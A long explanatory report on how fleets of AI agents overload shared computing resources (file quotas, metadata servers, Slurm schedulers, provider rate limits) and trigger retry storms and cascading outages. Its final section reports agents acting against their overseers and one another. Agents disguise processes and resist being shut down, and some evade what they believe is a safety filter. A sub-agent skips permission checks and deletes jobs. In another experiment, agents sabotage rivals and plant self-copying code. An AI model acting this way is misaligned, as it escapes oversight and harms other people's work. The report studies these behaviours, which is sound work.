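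Configuration problems caused 30 of the 120 failures. In 12 of these, one system silently ignored a setting it should have used, and in another six it unexpectedly overrode one. The user had entered a valid value, so checking the configuration file would not have revealed the problem.

Most of the 120 failures were easy to notice because 89 involved a crash. Only three of the 61 failures in handling data produced wrong results. Silent clashes may be more common than they are in this sample, which came from bug reports, because people are much more likely to report a crash than a plausible wrong number.

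## How do many agents exhaust storage, schedulers and rate limits?

Agents whose files and settings never conflict can still block one another's work by using up a shared resource. Which resource runs out first depends on what the agents are doing, but it is often a small quota that nobody was monitoring, such as the number of files an account may keep.

### Disk space and the number of files

Computing centres usually limit how many files a user can store as well as how much space they take up. *Common User Issues*, a page from the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), explains that trouble usually begins at 93% of either quota. On Stampede2, an older TACC machine, the home directory could hold 10 gigabytes and 200,000 files, according to ACCESS's *Stampede-2*. A user whose files averaged less than 50 kilobytes would therefore reach the file limit first.

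Agents that install software tend to create many small files. Suppose each of a researcher's ten agents sets up its own Python environment, with 20,000 files that take up 400 megabytes. Together, the environments use up the researcher's quota of 200,000 files but only 4 of the 10 gigabytes allowed. The error typically reads "disk quota exceeded", which is confusing for an agent that checks the disk and finds more than half the space free. Separate environments prevent the package conflicts described above, but they also multiply the number of files.

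A full home directory can stop even jobs that keep their data elsewhere. TACC warns that jobs on any file system may fail when the home directory is near its quota, because every job writes some data to a hidden folder there. One agent's software installation can therefore fill the home directory and break another agent's training run. If the second agent keeps retrying the write, the repeated failures strain the shared file system and affect people outside the project.

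### The metadata server

Lustre, a file system common on supercomputers, spreads the contents of files over many storage devices but relies on only a few metadata servers to keep track of them. The Stampede2 supercomputer had two for its whole home file system, which held about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). A program must contact a metadata server every time it opens or closes a file, so these servers can be overloaded even when the disks are half empty and mostly idle.

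Machine learning can generate a lot of this traffic. If a training program reads a million small images one file at a time, each pass through the data takes two million open and close operations. If fifty agents each run such a program and each pass takes an hour, they send almost 28,000 operations a second. TACC recommends opening files once at the start and closing them at the end, and avoiding workflows that need many small files.

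Directories have practical limits too. TACC considers a few hundred files in one directory probably fine and tens of thousands almost certainly too many. If 200 agents each save 100 result files to a shared directory, it will hold 20,000 files, even though each agent acted reasonably. *Lustre Best Practices*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, warns that creating too many files in a directory slows the system. It also warns against scripts that repeatedly test whether a file exists, which is an obvious way for an agent to check whether a job has produced its output.

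Deleting files also adds load. University of Bonn's *lustre best practices* advises against using the standard delete command on large numbers of small files, because the command requests each file's type, owner and other details before removing it. Agents that reach a file quota at the same time and start deleting files will slow the metadata server for everyone else.

### Memory, and then disk traffic

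Slurm normally tracks how much memory it has allocated to jobs on each node. Administrators can configure it to track only processors, however, and SchedMD notes that two jobs that each request all of a node's memory can then run there at the same time. If the node runs out of memory, Linux usually kills a process to free some, and that process may belong to the job that started first. TACC adds that running out of memory can leave a node unusable, so the next job sent there may also be affected.

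When a harness runs agents side by side on one large machine, no scheduler mediates between them. Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, used this arrangement to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that most runs peaked at several hundred agents on a single machine, each with its own copy of the code. The system ran for a week, made about 10 million tool calls and reached roughly 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

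Once Cursor had limited how much memory the agents could use, the disk became the bottleneck. Hundreds of agents were compiling the project at the same time, reading and writing many gigabytes of intermediate files every second. For example, if each compilation moves 2 gigabytes in a minute, one agent uses about 33 megabytes a second, which any modern disk can handle, but three hundred agents would use 10 gigabytes a second, which is more than most single drives can handle.

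The code was originally one large unit, so even a small change could mean a lot of compiling. In a later run, the agents split it into many self-contained packages. That run spent far less time waiting for compilation and had several times the throughput. Cursor had also changed the agents' instructions, so the split may not explain the whole gain. Lin gives no disk measurements by number of agents. Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that large groups of agents work, but that gives it little reason to invent a bottleneck, and the mechanism is simple enough to be believable.

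Lin notes that most of the files in the agents' copies were identical, and suggests storing one shared copy of each until an agent changes it. Giving every agent its own machine would remove the shared disk, but it would cost more.

### The scheduler

Slurm's central process keeps a record of every waiting and running job in memory, and by default it keeps finished jobs for five more minutes. The default maximum is 10,000 jobs. If 500 agents each submit an experiment as 20 jobs, one per setting, they fill the list, and the next person who submits a job gets an error. Combining the 20 runs into a job array (one submission that starts many similar jobs) doesn't help, because each run still counts as a job. Administrators can raise the maximum, and SchedMD recommends a separate cap for each user.

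On a well-tuned system, agents load the scheduler more by polling it than by submitting jobs. SchedMD's *High Throughput Computing Administration Guide* reports that Slurm has sustained 500 simple jobs per second. But its central process can serve at most 256 requests at a time, and answering each one usually requires a lock, which briefly gives one part of the program exclusive use of shared data. The part that starts jobs needs the same locks, so heavy polling makes jobs start later. In the worst case, the process runs out of memory and crashes, which can lose jobs.

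Computing centres disagree on how often a user's script may safely query the scheduler. TACC accepts a check every few minutes but not several a second. University of Zurich's *how to use cluster and filesystem nicely* warns that even checking every few minutes can put a heavy load on the scheduler. Both can be right, because the load depends on how many users are checking. If 1,000 agents each check every three minutes, they all follow TACC's rule but together send more than five requests a second.

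Far fewer than a thousand agents can overload a scheduler. The Technical University of Denmark's *Slurm operations* describes users bombarding the central process with many requests a second as a common experience. Cavalotti (2021), in *slurmctld DoS with a simple srun loop*, reported from Stanford that a single user could practically stop all scheduling with a simple loop inside a running job. Limits on the number of jobs did not prevent this, since the job had already started. This would count as one user's error under the one-at-a-time test, but it shows how little spare capacity some schedulers have.

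SchedMD responded with an optional limit on each user's requests, introduced in version 23.02. Each user has a bucket of 30 tokens, each request uses one, and by default the bucket gains two tokens per second. The limit would hardly slow an agent working alone. A hundred agents under one account share a single bucket, so after the first 30 requests each agent gets one request every 50 seconds on average. Nielsen (2023), in *RPC rate limit support*, described a milder version of this problem at DTU, where some users' software submitted 500 to 1,000 jobs at once. Even after Nielsen relaxed the settings, the log recorded only about two submissions every five seconds, a rate at which 1,000 jobs take over 40 minutes to submit.

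### Why the trouble arrives suddenly

A scheduler can work well for months, then become almost unusable after a small increase in the number of agents. The simplest queue model shows why. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and one server handles them in order, completing an average of μ per second when busy. The time each request takes is also random and follows an exponential distribution.

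Let W be the mean time from sending a request to getting the answer, and L the mean number of requests in the system. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average. Each takes 1/μ seconds, and so does the new one, which gives

W = (L + 1)/μ

Requests arrive at rate λ and stay for W seconds, so the number present is on average L = λW. Substituting this for L and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

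Suppose the scheduler can serve 100 requests a second and each agent sends one every ten seconds:

| Agents | Requests per second | Mean time to an answer | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 20 milliseconds | 1 |
| 900 | 90 | 100 milliseconds | 9 |
| 990 | 99 | 1 second | 99 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 10 seconds | 999 |
| 1,000 | 100 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

An idle scheduler responds in 10 milliseconds, and the first 500 agents raise that to 20. Increasing the number of agents from 990 to 999 adds nine seconds. A laboratory that measures 20 milliseconds with 500 agents and predicts 40 with 1,000 would therefore greatly underestimate the delay.

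Beyond 1,000 agents, the backlog grows steadily. With 1,100 agents, ten more requests arrive each second than the scheduler can serve. After 100 seconds, 1,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes ten seconds to get an answer, which is how long Slurm's commands wait by default before they time out.

In this model, W is 1/(1 − λ/μ) times as long as it would be on an idle server, which is 50 times as long at 98% of capacity and five times as long at 80%. GitHub (2026) reported that moving a third of the jobs on a strained cluster to spare machines cut the peak processor use of its cache from 98% to 80%. A cache with many processors doesn't behave exactly like a single queue, but the comparison suggests why a modest reduction in load was worth the effort.

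Some resources give no warning before they run out. The last file before a quota takes no longer to save than the first, and Slurm accepts the 10,000th job the same way as the first.

### How real schedulers differ from the formula

Requests from agents arrive in bursts. If a harness starts 1,000 agents at once and each checks the queue every ten minutes, the average is under two requests per second, which the scheduler in the table could serve easily. But if all the checks arrive together, the last agent waits ten seconds. Jobs can cause bursts too. SchedMD's *Large Cluster Administration Guide* explains that when a job on many nodes ends, the nodes may all report to the central process at the same moment. Slurm has a setting that spreads these messages out.

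Real schedulers also sometimes stop answering requests. Slurm's main scheduling loop runs every minute by default and can take up to two seconds, during which other operations wait. If requests arrive at 50 a second, a two-second pause leaves 100 waiting, and the scheduler in the table clears them in another two seconds. At 90 a second, the pause leaves 180 waiting, and the scheduler needs another 18 seconds to clear them because it can reduce the backlog by only ten a second.

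The capacity μ isn't fixed either. Slurm can raise it by considering groups of submissions together. In SchedMD's example, 100 jobs arrive within two seconds and the scheduling logic runs once instead of 100 times. Competition for locks lowers μ because a busy scheduler takes longer to handle each request, so the real curve can be steeper than the formula's.

An agent that waits for an answer before sending another request has at most one outstanding, so 1,000 such agents can never queue more than 1,000 requests, whatever the formula gives. This limit holds only while agents wait. If their commands time out and they send the same requests again, the scheduler may still spend time on the abandoned ones, and a brief overload can become self-sustaining.

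### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs in. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

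Polling this fast can be sensible for each agent. Suppose ten agents compete for openings, each opening goes to the first request that arrives after it appears, and the agents poll at random moments. An agent's chance of getting an opening is then its share of all the requests:

| What the agents do | Chance for one agent | Total requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| All ten poll once a second | 10% | 10 |
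| One polls 30 times a second, the others once | 77% for the fast one | 39 |
| All ten poll 30 times a second | 10% | 300 |
| One returns to once a second, the others stay at 30 | 0.4% for the slow one | 271 |

The first agent to poll faster gains a lot, so the others speed up too. Each ends up with the same chance as before, but the system now receives 30 times as many requests. If it can answer only 100 a second, the polling alone overloads it. An agent that slows down gets almost nothing unless the others slow down too.

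People have the same incentive, but they differ in how soon they think of exploiting it and how far they go. Anthropic presents the experiment as another example of agents acting alike, as with the matching branch names, and warns that this can make a shared resource scarce very suddenly.

Anthropic's brief account of the experiment doesn't give the number of agents, the model, the length of the run, the capacity of the queue or the number of runs. One program polling 30 times a second would need about 22 hours to make 2.4 million requests, whereas a hundred programs each polling at that rate would need 13 minutes. If the system could accept only 117 jobs, the polling wasted requests but no job slots, but if it could accept 1,000, the flood may have blocked most of the useful work. Anthropic describes the flooding as something that happened whenever agents couldn't coordinate, but the figures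 come from one run, which it may have picked because they were striking.

The account also omits the rule for accepting jobs, which determines whether agents gain by sending requests more often. A job in Slurm's queue keeps its place however often its owner checks on it, so fast polling gains nothing. But when the list of jobs is full and Slurm rejects new submissions, the first agent to submit after a job leaves the list gets the place. Agents that send few requests on a quiet cluster might therefore start retrying rapidly once it fills up.

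### Limits outside the cluster

Research agents also depend on services outside the cluster, especially the model provider. Providers commonly count requests per account. If an account is allowed 1,000 requests a minute and each agent makes 12, the limit is enough for 83 agents. With 84, whichever agent makes the next request after the limit is reached gets the error, so an agent that has made only a few requests may conclude that the service is broken.

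A provider can also run short of capacity for all its customers. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributed a series of outages and new usage limits in early 2026 to the growth of agents. Anthropic's Claude service for developers was down for almost 23 hours in the 90 days to April 8 (98.95% availability). Such an outage stops all of a laboratory's agents that rely on that provider.

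In October 2025, GitHub began work on increasing its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for 30 times its scale at the time, mainly because of agents. One proposed code change can involve storage, search, permissions, notifications, automated tests and several databases, so agents that submit more changes add load to all of these. But GitHub didn't blame agents for either of the two incidents it described in April 2026. One was a software fault and the other was probably an attack by a network of hijacked computers.

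GitHub's incidents in May 2026 are better examples of limits that nobody noticed until something reached them. On May 4, GitHub was reorganising a large database table while the site was running. This worked for several hours, until traffic rose towards its weekly peak and the two loads together used up the database's connections. On May 6, a table ran out of ID numbers because it stored them in 32 bits, which allow at most about 4.3 billion values. Nearly every attempt to start a new review comment failed for almost four hours. GitHub had already moved the main table to 64-bit numbers but had missed a second table that depended on it.

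The failure on May 5 involved a rate limit inside GitHub's own systems. GitHub was adding virtual machines to run customers' automated jobs, and the new machines, which each had to fetch their software from storage, together made more requests than the storage service allowed. GitHub had written code to slow down when this happened, but it didn't recognise the service's response as a reason to do so. About 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine failed, and some 8,500 requests for automated code review timed out. GitHub doesn't attribute this incident to agents, although it says they drive much of its growth in traffic. A harness can have the same fault if its agents treat a rate-limit error as an ordinary failure and immediately retry.

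## How does a brief overload become a cascading failure?

Most overloads end when their cause does, as when a scheduler clears its backlog after a brief pause. But an overload can also create extra work, sometimes enough to keep the system overloaded after the original cause is gone. Researchers call this a metastable failure. The most common form is a retry storm, in which clients resend so many failed requests that the service keeps failing. This becomes a cascading failure if it spreads to other systems that depend on the service.

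### A loop of retries

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied failures of this kind at cloud companies. The study's slides give an example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Another program on the same machines then takes some of their processing power, and capacity drops to 600. Requests now arrive faster than the service can answer them, so a queue builds up. Once the wait is longer than the clients' timeout (how long they wait before giving up), they resend their requests. If each client retries once, the load doubles to 1,400 requests a second.

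| Stage | Capacity per second | New requests | New requests plus retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| The other program interferes | 600 | 700 | 700, rising to 1,400 |
| The interference ends | 1,000 | 700 | 1,400 |

In the last row, the service has its full capacity back but still receives 400 more requests per second than it can handle. It spends most of that capacity on requests whose senders have already given up, so new requests also wait too long and their senders retry.

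The interference has already ended, so the load has to fall for the service to recover. As long as clients send every request twice, the service can catch up only if it receives fewer than 500 new requests a second. Turning away 250 of the 700 new requests each second would leave 450, or 900 with retries, and the queue would shrink by 100 requests a second. This works only if the clients that were turned away don't retry. Once the queue is short enough for answers to arrive in time, clients stop retrying and the service can take 700 new requests a second again.

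Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let C be the normal capacity, w_L the largest factor by which the overload can multiply the load, and w_C the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. A system always recovers once the trigger ends if its normal load is below

C / (w_L × w_C)

In the example, w_L is 2 and w_C is 1, so the service is in a stable state below 500 requests a second. Between 500 and 1,000, it is in a vulnerable state, where it copes well until a large enough trigger pushes it into the failed state. The trigger can be a spike in load or a drop in capacity. The sustaining effect is the loop, here the retries, that keeps the service in the failed state. If clients may retry twice, the limit of the stable state falls to 333, and if they may retry forever, there is no stable state.

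Operators often run systems in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a site that receives 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer. The requests time out, and because the site refills the cache from the database's answers, the cache stays empty.

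Cutting the load doesn't always end an overload. At Twitter, a test with unusually high traffic left one service with a long queue, which filled its memory. The service then spent more time on garbage collection (clearing data it no longer needed), which slowed its work and made the queue longer. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but the success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after they restarted it.

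### How close recovery and failure can be

Huang and colleagues also produced a retry storm on purpose, using a database with copies on three servers. It handled about 6,200 requests a second, and clients gave up after three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly cut the main server's processor time and watched whether the database recovered:

| Cut in processor time | Duration | Normal requests per second | Result |
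|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients made up to 20,000 attempts a second, about three times the normal rate, while successful requests fell by 90% to about 600 a second. The database was still failing when the run ended, several minutes after the server regained its full processor time.

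The exact boundary would probably shift in repeated runs. Still, an operator who had tested only the 78% cut would have concluded that the database could survive a ten-second slowdown. A laboratory that has survived several brief file system stalls could draw the same wrong conclusion about its cluster.

### Metastable failures in public incident reports

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies and found 21 metastable failures. The Twitter case brings the total to 22. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade. The outages most commonly lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days. About 45% of the triggers were hidden software bugs or engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration. About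 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load.

Many reports gave few details, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which failures were metastable. They looked for signs such as a temporary trigger, retries or a growing queue, and a recovery that required cutting the load. They marked several of the 21 failures as only plausible. Because they chose cases partly by these signs, the study may overstate how often retries sustain metastable failures and how often engineers have to cut the load to end them.

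The 4 in 15 figure covers only the worst AWS outages, because those are the only ones for which AWS commits to publishing a summary. The 21 cases are less than 4% of the 600 reports, which are not a random sample of incidents either. Metastable failures are probably rare among all failures but fairly common among the most damaging ones.

### Predicting which systems will get stuck

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple queue without retries either eventually empties or keeps growing. Retries add a third possibility, a metastable failure, where a server that can handle its normal load stays stuck with a full queue. The queue formula from the previous section doesn't include retries, so it can't produce this kind of failure.

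The model tracks how many requests are in the system and how many failed requests are waiting to be retried. For each combination, it calculates how the two numbers are most likely to change next. They tend to shrink when both are small, but tend to grow beyond a critical point.

In one simulation, a server that could handle 10 requests a second normally received 9.5. Clients gave up after nine seconds and retried up to three times. The researchers raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned it to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. When they instead reduced the load to 8 after the surge, the server recovered quickly. With three retries, the formula of Huang and colleagues guarantees recovery only below 2.5 requests a second, but a much smaller cut can be enough because the formula allows for the worst case, in which every request uses all its retries.

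Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, show that a server can stay overloaded after a surge ends, even when its normal load is only half its capacity. Their server could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients gave up after five seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if the limit was 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up before the server reaches their requests. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request the server accepts can get an answer in time. Lengthening a queue to reject fewer requests may therefore make a metastable failure more likely.

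Several of these researchers work at AWS, which already uses the tools to look for vulnerable settings in its services. The mathematical model runs in seconds, so engineers can try thousands of settings and run the slow tests on real machines only for the most worrying ones. Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions have little practical value until such a test confirms them. In their example, retries after the surge made up a 20% higher fraction of requests on real infrastructure than in the simulation, and they didn't yet know why.

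In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom of a cycle in which each part of a system disturbs the next by trying to correct its own problem. One of their cases comes from a large gaming platform that used a cluster manager, a program that keeps enough worker machines running. After several workers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they failed to send the regular signals that showed they were still running. The manager treated them as crashed, put them to sleep and woke replacements. Sleep took effect quickly but waking was slow, so even fewer workers were sharing the load when the replacements came up, and soon they missed their signals too. The number of active workers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

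Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command until the replacements are awake. They proved that it always recovers from temporary crashes, under assumptions that include a reliable estimate of how long waking takes. The proof doesn't require knowing why the workers missed their signals, which helps because engineers often discover such causes only after an outage.

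### The AWS outage of October 2025

A conflict between two copies of the same automated program started an AWS outage on the night of October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains that many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database, and find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly writes new plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, put the plans into effect.

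That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second copy had applied a much newer plan and was starting to delete old ones. Relying on its outdated check, the slow copy replaced the newer plan with its own, which the second copy then deleted because of its age. DynamoDB's main address no longer pointed to any servers, and the programs could not repair it.

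This accident combined a stale read with an overwrite. AWS ran several copies to make the system more reliable, but the accident would not have happened if they had run one at a time. If the slow copy had finished first, the newer plan would have replaced its plan before the clean-up. If the second copy had finished first, the slow copy's check would have rejected the old plan.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, still couldn't start new ones. Its management system keeps a lease on every physical server, which it has to renew every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. During the failure, leases had gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew them across the whole region, but it had so many to renew that attempts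 timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS had no established procedure for it. After several other attempts to fix it, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the management system's machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

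The system that sets up networking for new virtual machines then had its own backlog, which took until 10:36 a.m. to clear. Meanwhile, AWS started machines before their networks were ready. An automatic health check tested some of them too early, so its results alternated between failure and success, and it repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back. This slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered another automatic response that removed more capacity. Engineers ended that part of the outage by turning off that response at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m., over 14 hours after the address disappeared and almost 12 hours after engineers restored it.

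Something similar could happen on a cluster if its file system failed for an hour while hundreds of agents were working. When the file system came back, every agent might restart its jobs and reload its data at the same time. The file system would then face a heavier load than before the failure, even if each agent restarted its jobs only once.

### Congestion that blinds the operators

An earlier AWS outage, on December 7, 2021, shows why such failures can be hard to diagnose. AWS runs its monitoring and other basic services on an internal network, which connects to its main network through a set of devices. At 7:30 a.m., an automatic attempt to add capacity to one service set off a surge of connections from programs on the internal network (AWS, 2021). The surge overwhelmed the devices, connections slowed or failed, and the programs' retries kept the congestion going. The programs had well-tested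 rules for slowing down in this situation, but a hidden fault stopped the rules from working properly.

The congestion also cut off the live monitoring data that engineers needed to find its source. They relied on logs instead and first noticed errors in the internal DNS. By 9:28 a.m. they had moved the DNS traffic to other routes, which fixed those errors and helped several services but did not end the congestion. The tools for installing changes also ran on the internal network, which slowed each later attempt to end the congestion. The devices fully recovered at 2:22 p.m., almost seven hours after the surge.

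Agents on a cluster depend on the system they would be diagnosing. To find out why its job failed, an agent reads logs from the shared file system and queries the scheduler, but both may be unresponsive during an overload.

### What agents add to the loop

A conventional program usually responds to an error by retrying or giving up. An agent can also search for the cause, relaunch its jobs and try to repair whatever seems broken, and all of this uses resources.

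Suppose a metadata server can handle 10,000 operations a second, and each of 200 agents, together with its jobs, generates 30, which uses 60% of the server's capacity. The server then stalls for two minutes, and every job fails. The agents search directories for the cause and relaunch their jobs, which have to reload their data, so each agent now generates 80 operations a second. When the server returns, it receives 16,000 operations a second and can't keep up. The relaunched jobs time out, and the agents continue troubleshooting.

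These numbers are invented, but they show how the danger depends on the number of agents. The load can grow by a factor of 80/30, so the server is certain to recover only if its normal load is below 3,750 operations a second, the load from 125 agents. In normal operation it can support 333 agents. A laboratory could therefore increase its agents from 100 to 200 without noticing a problem until the first brief stall.

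A test with AI models has already reproduced the retry part of this loop. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) ran 100 conversations at once through failover software, which switches to a backup provider when the main one fails. The backup had a strict rate limit. When the software retried at fixed intervals, its retries kept the backup over the limit, and the whole system failed. Longer, randomised delays between retries solved the problem. The test used prepared conversations instead of agents working on tasks, but an agent's harness calls its model in much the same way. Pandey and Singh work for a company that makes failover software.

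Agents can also add several layers of retries. The library that calls a service may retry, and so may the tool that uses the library, the agent that uses the tool, and the harness that restarts the agent. If each of the four makes up to three attempts, one request can turn into 81. Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, suggest the real increase is usually much smaller. They simulated a chain of five services in which three failed 60% of their requests. Their formula gave a possible tenfold increase in load, but the simulated load rose by only 34%, mainly because full queues rejected requests. Even so, retries lowered the share of requests that succeeded from 55.4% to 41.5%.

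An agent's retry can also differ from a program's because the agent usually still has the failed attempt in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds that clearing the context first reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. An agent that keeps the record may therefore put more load on an overloaded service. But the agent may need that record to recognize that the service is down and that it should wait.

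The best evidence on investigation and repair comes from Cursor's browser project. Lin reports that Cursor at first required the code to be completely correct before every commit. Under this rule, one small error, such as a typo, could halt the whole system. Agents left their own tasks to fix the error, and many would "trample each other" in the process. In another case, many agents interfered with each other by simultaneously running the Git command that restores earlier versions of files.

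So agents do try to fix the same error, and their repairs interfere with each other. Lin doesn't say how many agents took part or how long the halts lasted. It is also unclear whether the halts continued after one agent had fixed the error, which would have made them metastable failures.

A repair can also spread a failure to other systems. Futurism's *Companies That Adopted AI Agents Alarmed to Discover They're Botching Incredibly Important Tasks* relays network engineer Sayali Patil's account of agents that tried to fix a slow connection by restarting a server while three other services depended on it under heavy traffic. The restart was much more disruptive than the slow connection. The account is second-hand and has few details, and one agent could have done the same damage alone. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects more such incidents as companies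 put agents in charge of keeping systems running, because agents are extremely complex software. This forecast is not evidence that agents make worse repairs than people do.

People also make repairs that strengthen the loop. After an AWS outage in 2014, engineers thought that servers had given up too soon on an overloaded service, so they made the servers keep retrying. Huang and colleagues describe a similar outage about a year later in which servers did not stop retrying. At Spotify, engineers responded to a retry storm by logging more details about failed requests, and the extra logging made each retry use more resources during the next storm. These changes affected the next outage, whereas an agent can make such a change within minutes, during the current overload.

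The rest of the cascade in the metadata server example is an inference. Many agents would probably relaunch failed jobs at about the same time, because copies of one model tend to act alike and would all see the failure at once. Their troubleshooting could then keep a real cluster overloaded after the original fault was gone, depending on how much load each agent added and for how long.

### Telling agents to stop

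Agents also have an advantage over conventional programs, because people can tell them to stop. Mehan and Saluja found retry code in 23 open-source projects, and every one kept its retry settings fixed whether the system was idle or collapsing. An agent, however, can read a notice that the file system is down until three o'clock and work on something else until then. The harness can also pause all its agents at once, which would cut the load much faster than asking hundreds of people to stop submitting jobs.

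Cursor's experience suggests that changing the instructions can work. It dropped the rule that every commit had to be completely correct, so agents could leave an error for whichever agent was responsible for that part of the code. Lin reports that the number of errors then stayed small and steady. But the code was rarely free of errors, so it needed a final clean-up before release.

An instruction to stop may not reach the agents if it travels through the system that has failed. Even if the instruction arrives, background programs can keep running after the agent that started them has paused. Such programs did the polling in Anthropic's job queue experiment. Jobs waiting in the queue will also start as planned unless someone cancels them.

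Work should also restart gradually. In October 2025, AWS lifted its limits on new virtual machines in steps over almost two and a half hours. If all 200 agents in the metadata server example resumed at once, their jobs would load their data together and could overload the server again.

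## What do agents do when other agents get in their way?

An agent that notices something disrupting its work may start to interfere with other agents on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes a case from the company's own computers. Mythos 5 agents were working on mathematics problems, and a faulty harness sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and rate limits. Many of them shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to stop others from shutting them down. Some disguised their processes, and some set up programs to attack others automatically.

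One agent's work on a mathematics problem doesn't normally prevent another's, so the shared workspace was apparently the only thing these agents had to conflict over. If they had taken turns, each would have found no other agent running. The case therefore passes the one-at-a-time test, even though the agents acted deliberately.

At least some of the agents didn't realise that other agents were ending their processes. They decided that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and ending the processes when it found certain keywords, so they changed their wording. The mistake is understandable, because a process that another agent has stopped can look just like one that Linux has ended to free memory. But these agents were trying to evade what they believed was a safeguard, which is arguably more serious than a conflict over a directory. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of the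 model found no overtly malicious actions.

### How rare such fights are

Anthropic observed only one fight of this kind, though its monitoring covered most internal use of Mythos 5. Several other kinds of misbehaviour were more common, but each still appeared in less than 0.01% of the responses it checked.

However, most of those responses probably came from agents with no other agent in their directory. To estimate how often agents fight when they share a workspace by mistake, we would need to know how many did so and how many of those fought. Anthropic gives neither number, saying only that "many" of the agents in this case fought.

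Monitoring also misses some agents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring the sub-agents, and people noticed them only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks.

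If Anthropic can't be sure whether that deletion was a mistake, an agent that lost its jobs would have even less evidence to judge by. It might suspect an attack and retaliate.

The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's main threat model for misalignment covers intentional harm but not honest mistakes. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that carelessness, for example in starting a group of sub-agents, can lead to misaligned behaviour later. Similarly, in the mathematics case, a harness fault came first and deliberate interference followed.

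### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that deliberately provoked such conflicts. It gave three copies of one model the same Python program and told each copy to convert it to a different language. In the examples Anthropic quotes, the languages were Rust, TypeScript and Go. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the Python program ran on a fourth. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model.

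The agents could not all follow their instructions, because each was supposed to replace the same program. An agent that installed its Rust version might find the TypeScript version running a few minutes later. Agents of every model tested quickly assumed this was deliberate obstruction, and began sabotaging the others and protecting their own work. They shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access and planted harmful code, some of which copied itself or appeared to come from a different agent.

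A calculation with invented numbers shows why an agent might turn to force. Suppose it needs 20 uninterrupted minutes to build its program, and its rivals stop the build at random moments, once every five minutes on average. The probability that an attempt finishes is then exp(−20/5), or about 1.8%. If the agent has to start from the beginning each time, it needs about 55 attempts on average, which take around four and a half hours, longer than the experiment lasted. If it locks its rivals out first, the build takes 20 minutes. An agent that considers only its own task can therefore gain a lot from force, and its rivals can gain just as much.

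### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent won by locking the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for example by standing down.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

Anthropic's text gives an exact share only for truces between Mythos 5 agents, but it describes the main differences between models:

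| Model | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | most runs settled within two hours |
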